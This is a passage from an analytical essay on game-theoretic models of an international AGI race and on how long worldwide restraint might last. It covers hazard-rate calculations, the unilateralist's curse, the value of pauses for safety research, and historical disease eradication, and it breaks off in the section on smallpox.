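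If its rival is holding back, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. Suppose coming first (A) is worth 100, coming second (B) is worth nothing, and x is 0.2. Accelerating alone then raises the country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, which is worth 30. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 30, but mutual restraint is an equilibrium if c is above 30. If the rival is already accelerating, the country will lose c either way, so it accelerates too, however large c is.

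Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for the stag hunt model in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. Suppose a country believes that building superintelligence alone carries a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order it leads. If its competitor builds first, the chances are 60% for extinction and 40% for a world order the competitor leads. A country that expects its competitor to rush has good reason to rush too, because coming first means a lower risk and a better world if things go well. But if neither rushes, the risk might be only 10%, with a world order somewhere between the two, so a country that expects its competitor to hold back would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk by rushing.

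Suppose a state values leading the world at 1, living under its rival's leadership at 0, the mixed order at 0.5, and extinction at −D. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 0.45 − 0.1D and rushing is worth 0.5 − 0.5D. Restraint is better if D exceeds 0.125, so extinction needs to be only slightly worse than living under the rival's leadership. This threshold depends heavily on how much the delay reduces the risk of extinction. If mutual restraint reduced the risk only to 45%, rather than 10%, D would have to exceed 4.5.

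*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had already called the race a trust dilemma, another name for this structure. It pointed out that if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing believe, a race also makes war between great powers more likely. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

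### Leaders and laggards

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how large the cost of catastrophe must be for a state to prefer pausing, using a model in which one state can be ahead. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the model, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs C. A state that races and wins avoids catastrophe with probability s, while a state that pauses and wins always avoids it. They set s at 0.85, a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys.

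Racing also brings a speed advantage B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence can be built. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability. Writing P for a state's own chance of winning in that case, the thresholds are:

- It keeps to a mutual pause if C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.
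- It pauses even while the other races if C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

In this example, W = 1, so the loser gets nothing, and σ = 0.1. Two equal rivals who both pause each have a 50% chance of a safe win. If one races alone, its chance of coming first rises to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which falls below the 0.5 it would get if both paused once C exceeds about 1.6. The table also shows the case where one state leads by 0.2.

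| State | Keeps to a mutual pause if C exceeds | Pauses even if the other races if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader, with a lead of 0.2 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Laggard, 0.2 behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The leader wins 88% of the time if both pause, so it has little to gain by racing. The laggard would win only 12% of the time, but racing alone would raise that to 38%, which makes it the weak link. This fits poorly with a common view that the most advanced developer is the one others need to restrain.

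Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable:

- Preemption: both states race. For equal rivals, this happens when C is below 1.6.
- Trust: both pausing and both racing are stable. For equal rivals, this is the range from 1.6 to 8.9.
- Subversion: the leader pauses and the laggard races. With a lead of 0.2, this happens when C is between 1.35 and 3.6.
- Safe Harmony: both pause without needing any assurance. Equal rivals reach it when C exceeds 8.9. With a lead of 0.2, a C above 3.6 is enough, because the laggard knows the leader will pause anyway.

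In the Trust world, a state's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to pause. The payoffs imply that, to pause itself, an equal rival needs to be 79% confident that the other will pause if C is 2, 48% confident if C is 3, and only 20% confident if C is 5. Inspections that raised confidence from 40% to 80% would therefore change the rival's choice in the first two cases but not in the third, where 40% is already enough.

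These thresholds fall if losing is less terrible. When W is 0.7, equal rivals keep to a mutual pause if C exceeds 0.8, and the laggard does if C exceeds 2.2. Greater uncertainty also helps, because a state that is unsure whether it can win gains less from trying. With σ at 0.2 and W back at 1, the threshold for equal rivals is again about 0.8.

A "pause" in this model still ends with one state building superintelligence safely, and the laggard breaks the pause partly because it expects to lose the race that follows. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, assumes instead that nothing happens if neither side builds. Building alone is then worthwhile only if the chance of doom is below W/(W + D), where W is now the gain from winning and D the loss from doom, both compared with nobody building. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.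 The harm from losing the race doesn't appear in the formula, because a state that is sure of its rival's restraint does not expect to lose. A laggard that believed an open-ended ban would hold could therefore find it easier to accept than a pause that ends in a race it will probably lose.

### If the rival will race anyway

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that no catastrophe is bad enough to deter a race. The first state to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π, the AGI is safe and produces a benefit V, of which the other state gets a share S. Otherwise, both states suffer a loss D. The payoffs are

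- for the leader, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- for the follower, SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it doesn't affect which a state prefers. Leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π]. If I is 1, π is one half, and the follower gets nothing (S = 0), a state prefers to lead once V exceeds 2, whether D is 100 or 1,000. Deployment is worth more than nothing only if V exceeds 102 in the first case and 1,002 in the second. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive if its rival also refrains.

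But Tan compares leading with following and leaves out the case where both states wait. If D is 100 and V is 50, the expected payoff is −26 for leading and −50 for following. If waiting together is worth zero, a state that trusts its rival should wait. Tan defends the omission by saying that the race is already under way, so the rival's acceleration is the default, whereas the RAND model describes a choice before the race. The catastrophe also cancels out in the RAND model once the rival accelerates, so the two analyses differ mainly on whether a state can still expect its rival to stop.

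Tan also predicts that "warning shots", disasters too small to end civilisation, will not slow the race. That follows if they change only how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. But a warning shot could still slow the race by making each government believe that the other has become frightened enough to stop.

A state has more reason to break restraint if it believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If it thinks its AGI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5, leading gains it an extra 0.1 × D, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With D at 100, the premium is 10, which exceeds the deployment cost of 1, so the state would deploy even if AGI had no economic value. The premium grows with D, so a state that fears catastrophe more is also more eager to go first. The same premium appears in Carlsmith's example, with risks of 50% and 60%, and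 in Amodei's hope of getting ahead of less careful developers. Two states can each believe that their own AGI would be safer, though at least one of them must be wrong.

One remedy is to share the prize. In the example with equal safety, raising the follower's share from nothing to 40% raises the prize value at which leading becomes attractive from 2 to 10. If the follower gets half, no prize is large enough to make leading attractive. In the RAND formula, the temptation to accelerate also disappears as B approaches A. But a state would have to trust the winner to hand over its share after the winner had become far more powerful.

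### Defection by someone who thinks it is safe

So far, both states have agreed on the danger. Suppose equal rivals face the same contest as before, where racing alone raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but one government thinks the risk of catastrophe is 5% instead of 15%. It will keep to a mutual pause only if a catastrophe is at least about 7 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 1.6 times. If it thinks the risk is 1%, a catastrophe must be about 38 times as bad. A modest difference in technical judgement about the risk can therefore affect whether a state keeps to the pause more than a large difference in how it weighs catastrophe against winning.

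Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. But a government can sign a declaration without giving anything up, so these are weak evidence of what it would sacrifice. Carlsmith notes that an actor who does not believe in the danger will rush regardless of what others do, and would not want an agreement under which everyone slows down. Assurances that the other side is complying would not slow such an actor down.

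Disagreement can cause defection even when nobody is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects them all. Each member wants to act only if the action would be good for the group, but each has a slightly wrong estimate of its value, and the member with the highest estimate decides whether it happens.

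Suppose five governments estimate the value of building AGI now, in arbitrary units, and the true value is −1. Their estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.5 and +0.3. The average, −0.92, is nearly right, and four of the five want to wait, but the fifth builds it because its own estimate is positive.

If each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly thinking the action good, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the action's true value is −1 and the actors' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is 16%. The probability that at least one actor is wrong is then 29% with two actors, about 50% with four and 82% with ten. The formula assumes independent errors, but governments read much of the same research. Ten of them may therefore be equivalent to only a few independent judges, though they are also more likely to be wrong together.

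Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought it likely that the Germans were working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this set off the British atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed. Restraint ended because one person overestimated a rival, but others might well have ended it soon afterwards, since scientists elsewhere were making similar discoveries.

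Actors who know about the curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one of the paper's examples, where the action is as likely to be good as bad, an actor should go ahead only if its estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, or 1 when there are four. If the true value is −1, this rule would cut the chance that at least one of four actors mistakenly goes ahead from 50% to about 9%. The rule works only if every actor follows it, and a government that is confident in its judgement may see no need to.

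Bostrom and colleagues propose a broader "principle of conformity", under which people who find themselves alone in favour of such an action should be reluctant to take it. A critical reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, notes that they concede that history does not support the principle. This is a serious objection to using it as a general rule, but a weaker one where a single mistake could be final, because the historical record of acting alone includes only mistakes that people survived.

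### Whether more rivals make things worse

The curse gets worse as the number of actors grows, and coordination also gets harder in laboratory experiments. Armstrong and colleagues usually find more danger with more teams, but Polborn finds less. The table compares their results for two and five competitors. For Polborn, π is 0.1. For Armstrong and colleagues, μ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, so each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The levels depend on these arbitrary settings, so only the direction of change matters.

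| Model | Two competitors | Five competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Polborn, α = 3 | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| Polborn, α = 30 | 42% | 32% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, everyone knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

The difference comes from whose carelessness can cause the catastrophe. In the Armstrong model, a team's corner-cutting does harm only if that team wins. When no team knows its own or anyone else's capability, each of five equal teams wins one time in five, so it bears the extra risk it creates only that often. With more teams, each bears that risk less often, but a small cut in safety still improves its chance of winning by the same amount, so each has more reason to cut corners.

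In Polborn's model, a player that becomes the most reckless raises the risk of catastrophe whether or not it wins, and the catastrophe is just as bad for that player however many others compete. But each player gains less from a little extra recklessness when there are more competitors, because it is less likely to decide who wins.

Neither result always holds. In the Armstrong model, if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks. Polborn's result requires that the keenest player value the prize no more than avoiding a catastrophe. It also assumes that this player's keenness stays the same as the group grows, although larger groups are more likely to include someone very keen. With α at 3, five players face a risk of 8.5% if the keenest one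 has π = 0.2, which is higher than the risk for two players with π = 0.1.

Polborn also assumes that one unknown threshold applies to everybody, so five equally reckless systems are either all safe or all unsafe. If their failures were independent and the players behaved as before, two systems with a 6.7% risk each would give a total risk of 13%, and five with a 4.5% risk each would give 21%. AGI developers use similar methods but make different mistakes, so the truth probably lies between these two cases, and it would be unwise to rely on extra rivals for safety.

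### Time, secrecy and politics

In most of these models, each side chooses once. Abraham and colleagues also study countries that choose again every round, earning ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. Suppose accelerating alone would bring a net gain of 10 if AGI arrived in that round, and each country sticks to one policy. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving per round, restraint survives only if it earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn at least 10 more per round. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI comes closer.

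Each country might hold back because it knows the other would respond to a breach by accelerating for good. If AGI is still distant, this threat can work as long as mutual restraint benefits both more in the meantime than mutual acceleration would. But the chance to retaliate ends when someone builds AGI, so a country that expects its breach to succeed quickly has little punishment to fear. Having to choose restraint repeatedly also gives every country more chances to defect.

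The two-country models also assume that each side knows the other's costs and shares its view of the danger. More information would not always help. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, even their own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Abraham and colleagues find that countries need ways to verify each other's restraint. Whether a rival is complying is a separate question from how close it is to AGI, but inspectors who check its data centres may have trouble learning whether it is complying without also learning how close it is.

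Finally, a state contains players whose preferences differ and change over time. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government competes for power every four years, which may reward decisions that harm the country later. A company may want to race when its government does not, or the reverse. If restraint has to last for decades, Polborn's keenest player could be a future government.

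## How quickly does a small yearly risk of defection add up?

Restraint that has a 99% chance of lasting through any given year has a 98% chance of lasting two years (0.99 × 0.99), but only a 61% chance of lasting fifty. The hazard rate is the chance per year that restraint fails catastrophically, given that it has held so far. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − λ)^t. For small λ, this is almost the same as e^(−λt), which is easier to work with. λt is called the cumulative hazard. The table gives the chance of failure within a given time, 1 − e^(−λt).

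| Hazard rate | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.2% a year | 2% | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% a year | 10% | 26% | 39% | 63% |
| 3% a year | 26% | 59% | 78% | 95% |

For restraint to have a 90% chance of lasting 50 years, the cumulative hazard can be at most −ln 0.9, or 0.105, which averages about 0.2% a year. For a 99% chance, the limit is 0.02% a year.

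These limits apply to the whole world's combined risk. If N actors each have an independent yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does so in t years is (1 − p)^(Nt), or about e^(−Npt). For ten such actors to stay within a combined limit of 0.2% a year, each can have a yearly risk of only 0.02%, or an average of one failure every 5,000 years.

### Counting the people who could end civilisation

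*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), by the physician John Sotos, applies this formula to biotechnology. Sotos supposes that E actors have the means to end civilisation and that each has a yearly probability P of using them, on purpose or by accident. Civilisation ends the first time anyone does, so it has an even chance of lasting more than about 0.7/(E × P) years.

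Sotos puts E at about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilisation to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, each leader's yearly risk would have to stay below 0.035%. If 10,000 people had the means, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of using them in a given year, the total risk would reach 1% within 10 years. With a million such people, each person's yearly chance would have to be 100 times smaller to keep the total risk the same.

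Sotos based the figure of 10,000 on a database of medical research, in which up to 180,000 people had each written at least five articles on genetic techniques over eight years. The figure of one million comes from imagining a future in which about 200,000 hospitals employ people who engineer viruses to treat patients. Authorship is a poor measure of how many people could end civilisation, since an author would also have to make a weapon and spread it. Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms than write about genetic techniques. The more reliable result is that the formula multiplies E by P, so doubling the number of capable actors (E) does as much harm as doubling the recklessness of each (P).

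*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes the problem but does not estimate such numbers. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent serious crimes by individuals, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have widely varying motives. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

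One of Bostrom's examples is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Very few people want to destroy a city, but among billions there would be enough to cause devastation. In another kind of vulnerability, only a few powerful actors can cause the devastation, but they have strong incentives to risk it. Bostrom imagines that physicists in 1942 had found a 1% chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. The Manhattan Project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany wouldn't wait.

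AGI would resemble the second case while only a few states and companies could build it, and would come closer to the first if it became cheap. But anyone who wants AGI's benefits and underestimates its danger might cause a catastrophe without being a nihilist, so the yearly risk per capable actor could be far higher than one in ten million.

Bostrom's remedies depend on who poses the danger. If anyone could cause mass destruction, states would have to watch people closely enough to intercept their preparations. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world output, assuming about $140 per person a year. If the states themselves were the danger, surveillance would not help, because they would need a reliable way to restrain one another.

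### When the risk rises or falls

A hazard rate is unlikely to stay constant for decades. For a rate λ(s) that varies with time s, the chance of surviving until time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds).

The integral, called the cumulative hazard, is the area under the hazard-rate curve. Two histories with the same area have the same chance of survival, whether the danger comes early or late.

Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every five years, perhaps because falling computing needs let more actors build AGI. The chance of failure is then 2% by year 10, 10% by year 20, 37% by year 30, 84% by year 40 and more than 99.9% by year 50. Restraint has an even chance of lasting 33 years, compared with 693 years if the hazard had stayed at 0.1%. Even slow growth matters over long periods. Sotos finds that if the number of dangerous actors grows by 1% a year, a median lifetime of 600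 years falls to about 190.

Now suppose the hazard starts ten times higher, at 1%, but shrinks by 5% a year. The yearly risks, 1%, 0.95%, 0.9025% and so on, add up to 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, even if the series never ends. Restraint therefore has an 82% chance of lasting forever. Most of the danger comes early, so the chance of lasting just the first 50 years is only slightly higher, at 83%.

Restraint can last indefinitely only if its cumulative hazard stays finite. A yearly risk that falls towards zero can still add up without limit. If the risk is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on, the sum grows without limit and failure is eventually certain. But it grows so slowly that the chance of failure is only about 13% after a million years. For a policy that has to last decades, the size of the cumulative hazard over that period matters much more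 than whether it stays finite forever.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a similar example in *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in the forum post *What is existential security?* If the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential) stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Ord proposes treating the total risk as a "risk budget" shared among all future generations. The post adds that a constant risk can also be acceptable if it is low enough. For example, a risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to about 1% over a trillion years.

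Whether the yearly risk of defection from AGI restraint rises or falls depends on how fast dangerous capability and defensive capacity grow. The Australian Treasury's lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) treats the probability of extinction as rising with the stock of dangerous capability and falling with defensive capacity. It argues that private incentives favour building capability, which brings profits and strategic advantage, over defence, because much of the benefit of defence goes to rivals and future generations. Restraint can slow the growth of dangerous capability, but it doesn't lower the yearly risk over time if computing power and knowledge keep spreading faster than the means of control.

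### From an attempt to a catastrophe

The yearly risk is easier to judge in parts. A defection causes a catastrophe only if someone tries to build a prohibited system, nobody stops them, they succeed, and the system then causes one. The yearly risk is the product of the chances of these four steps, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. If these chances are 5%, 20%, 50% and 50%, the risk is 0.25% a year, or about 12% over 50 years.

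These numbers are only illustrative, but splitting the risk into separate factors helps to compare policies. The number of capable actors affects how often someone makes an attempt. Enforcement lowers the chance that an attempt goes unstopped, and may also deter some attempts. Restricting chips and expertise makes success less likely. Defences lower the chance that a finished system causes a catastrophe.

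Halving any of the four factors halves the hazard rate, which cuts the 50-year risk from 12% to about 6%. But the effect of a ten-percentage-point reduction depends on the factor's starting value. If enforcement lowers the share of attempts that go unstopped from 20% to 10%, the hazard rate halves, whereas if defences lower the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 40%, the rate falls by only a fifth.

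In this example, half of the successful attempts do not lead to a catastrophe, but they still end restraint in its original form because AGI then exists. The chance that someone succeeds within 50 years is 22%, twice the chance that someone succeeds in that time and the first success is catastrophic.

The factors are not independent, because the actors who are hardest to stop are also the most likely to succeed. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) describes Sandberg and Nelson's model of bioterrorism, in which an attacker must complete a series of steps, such as having the idea, testing it, avoiding capture and scaling it up. Weak actors are more numerous, but powerful ones account for most of the risk because they are more likely to complete every step. The review also reports a search that found no group with both the desire and the ability to destroy humanity.

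The same effect can distort an estimate for AGI. Suppose that each year there is a 4% chance that a small group tries to build it and a 1% chance that a great power does. The small group has a 5% chance of going unstopped and, if unstopped, a 10% chance of success. For the great power, these chances are 80% and 90%. If success has a 50% chance of being catastrophic, the hazard rate is 0.37% a year, which gives a 17% chance of catastrophe over 50 years. The great power causes 97% of this risk, although it makes only a fifth of the attempts. An estimate based on averages across all attempts, with a 20% chance of going unstopped and a 26% chance of success if unstopped, would put the hazard rate at 0.13% and the 50-year risk at 6%. This is too low because most unstopped attempts come from the great power, so 74% of unstopped attempts succeed.

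If the hazard is high, halving it makes much less difference. At 5% a year, the chance of failure over 50 years is 92%, and at 2.5% it is still 71%. Similarly, Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from an easily available weapon by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people would be enough to do it. If the number needed could equally well lie anywhere across four orders of magnitude, halving the number of willing people would save civilisation in only about one case in 13. If one person were enough, reducing their number would hardly help unless it fell to zero.

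### When risks share causes

Adding up the risks from ten actors assumes that their decisions are independent. If each has a 0.1% risk of defecting each year, the total is about 1% a year, or a 39% chance of failure over 50 years. But if all ten would defect in the same kind of crisis and at no other time, and such a crisis has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the total is also 0.1% a year, or a 5% chance of failure over 50 years. If each actor's risk stays the same, shared causes make it less likely that at least one defects, because the defections overlap.

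A shared cause can also raise every actor's risk of defecting at once. A war between the United States and China, for example, might end inspections everywhere and convince each government that the others had resumed development. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% while an agreement holds and 5% after it collapses, and the agreement has a 0.5% chance of collapsing each year. The chance of a catastrophe within 50 years is then about 18%, compared with 5% if the agreement could not collapse, so an estimate based only on how states behave under the agreement would miss most of the risk.

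Each actor's estimated risk therefore has to include the crises that make the actors' decisions correlated. It would be a mistake to estimate the risks for normal times and then reduce the total because of the correlation.

### When nobody knows the rate

Suppose the hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3% a year. The chance that restraint lasts 50 years is 95% in the first case and 22% in the second, for an average of 59%. Using the average rate, 1.55%, would give only 46%. The average rate overstates the danger because if the rate is high, restraint probably fails early, and the high rate in later years then makes no difference.

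In this example, the total chance of failure is 41%, and 39 percentage points of that come from the case where the rate is 3%. Finding out whether the rate is 3%, and fixing the problem if it is, would help far more than a small improvement in both cases.

If restraint survives the first 50 years, the probability that the rate is low rises from 50% to 81%, and the expected hazard falls from 1.55% to 0.65% a year. The chance of surviving another 50 years is also 81%, compared with 59% for the first 50. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that this pattern is general. The Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last longer still, can arise even if nothing becomes more robust, because long survival is evidence that the rate was low all along.

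Uncertainty about a single rate that applies to everyone raises the expected chance of survival, as Ord's analysis implies. Sotos claims the opposite, that a spread in P around its average lowers the chance of survival. That is true if P differs between actors in a known way, although the effect is tiny unless one of them is very likely to act. If one actor has a 2% risk and another has none, the chance of getting through a year is 98%, compared with 98.01% if both have a 1% risk.

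Ord traces the idea of estimating risk from past survival to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If we initially treat every yearly risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely, after n years without a failure, the chance of failure in the next year is 1/(n + 2). After 50 years, that chance is 1.9%, and restraint would have about an even chance of lasting another 50 years. Laplace's starting assumption is too pessimistic for most agreements, and the record of earlier bans could be used to choose a better one.

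Even so, a few decades without failure reveal little about the low rates that long-term restraint requires. If the hazard were 6% a year, the chance of lasting 50 years without a failure would be only 5%, so a clean record would be strong evidence against a rate that high. But if the hazard were 1%, the chance would be 61%. Ruling out a rate of 0.2% with the same confidence as 6% would take about 1,500 years without a failure.

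Past survival is also weak evidence about new conditions. In *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute interview about his book, Ord argues that humanity's 2,000 centuries of survival put the risk from natural causes below about one in 1,000 per century. That record provides no such reassurance about dangers that began with nuclear weapons. Similarly, thirty years of restraint while only three states could build AGI would be weak evidence that restraint would last through the following decade if thirty states could build it.

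Ord's mathematics leads to a similar warning. If a hazard grows as a fixed power of time, uncertainty about its size can still produce a Lindy effect, in which a long record of restraint is a reason to expect it to last. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as it would by doubling every five years, so a good record would then be no reason to expect a long future.

### Whether a dangerous period can end

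If restraint only has to last until people know how to build AGI safely, a moderate yearly risk of defection may be tolerable. A similar question arises in the wider debate about existential risk. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", which a civilisation enters when technology gives it the power to destroy itself. It might leave this period by learning to limit what people do with that power.

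The philosopher David Thorstad tests this idea in *High risk, low reward*. In his model, humanity faces a high risk r per century for N centuries and a much lower risk afterwards. The chance of reaching safety is (1 − r)^N. If r is 20%, that chance is 64% for a dangerous period of two centuries, 33% for five and 11% for ten.

Thorstad uses the model to estimate the value of reducing existential risk. With a risk of 0.1% per century after the dangerous period ends, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 extra centuries of human existence if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but only about a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. Surviving this century gains little if later dangers will probably destroy humanity anyway. The reduction has astronomical value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

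Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a change:

- Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they do not explain why this should happen quickly, or how it would reduce risk enough.
- The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, since they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. Thorstad objects that the main dangers come from new technology instead of consumption, and that countries tend to underspend on safety because it is a global public good.
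- Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but those are a small part of the total. Settlements close to Earth would give little protection from a hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease.

Ord's partial answer is that some achievements, such as better institutions or a better understanding of the dangers, reduce risk in many later periods. Risk can therefore keep falling even if effort doesn't keep growing. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover.

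Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one entity that manages the risks. He says this argument raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. Researchers could end the need for AGI restraint by learning to control AGI systems, which is a more specific route than a general growth in wisdom. But Thorstad's two conditions still apply. That work has to finish before restraint is likely to fail, and whatever replaces restraint has to be much safer.

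Thorstad's 20% risk per century equals a constant hazard of only 0.22% a year, which is close to the limit for a 90% chance of lasting 50 years. A restraint agreement that met this limit would work well for delaying AGI for a few decades, but poorly as a permanent arrangement.

### How much time safety research might need

Several economic models from late 2026 combine hazard rates with the growth of safety knowledge. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes state hazard, the danger of keeping systems at a given level of capability, from step hazard, the danger of moving to a higher level. A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard, which falls as safety research progresses.

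In that paper's baseline, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. State hazard and step hazard each contribute half. Three quarters of the total comes in the second half of the capability scale, which takes only the last three months of a full-speed takeoff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same hazard model and attributes the 75% figure to the AI Futures Project. Both papers count only the risk during the takeoff.

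Delay reduces the danger by giving safety knowledge time to grow, which lowers both state hazard and step hazard. Without that growth, going more slowly would not help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that state hazard grows with the time spent at each level, and that step hazard does not depend directly on speed. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36. One extra year at the beginning would therefore reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 39%, and three years would reduce it to about 6%.

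That rate has not been measured. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) obtains almost the same figure by fitting its model to a judgement about risk. If progress were ten times slower, a year of research would cut the later hazard by 10%, and three years would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 64%.

Adding a risk of defection to this model gives an estimate of the best length for a period of restraint. Suppose restraint begins before dangerous systems exist and has a constant yearly hazard of defection, λ. After T years, development resumes with a cumulative hazard of 1.39 × e^(−gT), where g measures the speed of safety research. Another year of restraint is worthwhile as long as it reduces the later hazard by more than λ.

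| Effect of a year of research on later hazard | Yearly hazard of defection | Best length of restraint | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.36 | 1% | 5 years | 94% |
| × 0.36 | 0.2% | 6 years | 99% |
| × 0.90 | 1% | 26 years | 70% |
| × 0.90 | 0.2% | 41 years | 90% |

Without any restraint, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 25%. If research is fast, a few years of restraint are enough, and it hardly matters whether the yearly risk of defection is 0.2% or 1%. If research is slow, restraint has to last for decades, so reducing that risk matters much more.

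The calculation assumes that research continues at the same speed during restraint. It might not, because more capable models can change how productive safety research is, and a ban would keep researchers from studying them. But if a defector also used the new safety knowledge, defection would become less dangerous during restraint, and it would make sense to wait longer.

Starting a pause late is much more dangerous. Suppose it begins when the existing systems already have a state hazard of 2% a month. If each year of research multiplies that hazard by 0.36, the chance of catastrophe from those systems is about 21% even if the pause lasts forever. If each year multiplies it by 0.90 instead, the chance is about 90%.

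A safe method would also have to reach every capable actor. If it were slow or expensive, a defector could ignore it, and the weakest-link problem would continue even after the research had succeeded. A remaining hazard of 0.2% a year would add about another 10% chance of catastrophe over the following 50 years. That hazard would fall only if the safe method were cheap enough for everyone to prefer it, or if those who had it could stop or withstand a system built without it.

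## How long have earlier cases of worldwide restraint lasted?

Past efforts at worldwide cooperation give some evidence of how often one participant fails to do its part, but a single failure did far more harm in some than in others. A country that fails to eliminate a disease can reinfect all the rest, whereas a weapons ban usually keeps most of its benefit even if one country makes the banned weapons.

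### Smallpox and polio

Disease eradication is the clearest example of a weakest-link good. In 1958, when 60% of the world's population lived in areas with endemic smallpox, the Soviet Union proposed a global campaign to the World Health Organization (WHO). Miller, Barrett and Henderson's *Control and Eradication* reports that about 30 countries stopped transmission over the next seven years, but the disease persisted in the Indian subcontinent, Indonesia, Brazil and most of sub-Saharan Africa. WHO began a more intensive effort in 1967, with a yearly budget of only $2.4 million.

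Vaccinating whole populations against smallpox was slow, so health workers increasingly searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. According to the Center for Global Development, five countries still had smallpox in 1973. WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, after two years of searching had found no more cases. Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate because its rash made infections visible, no animal carried it, and one vaccination gave years of protection.

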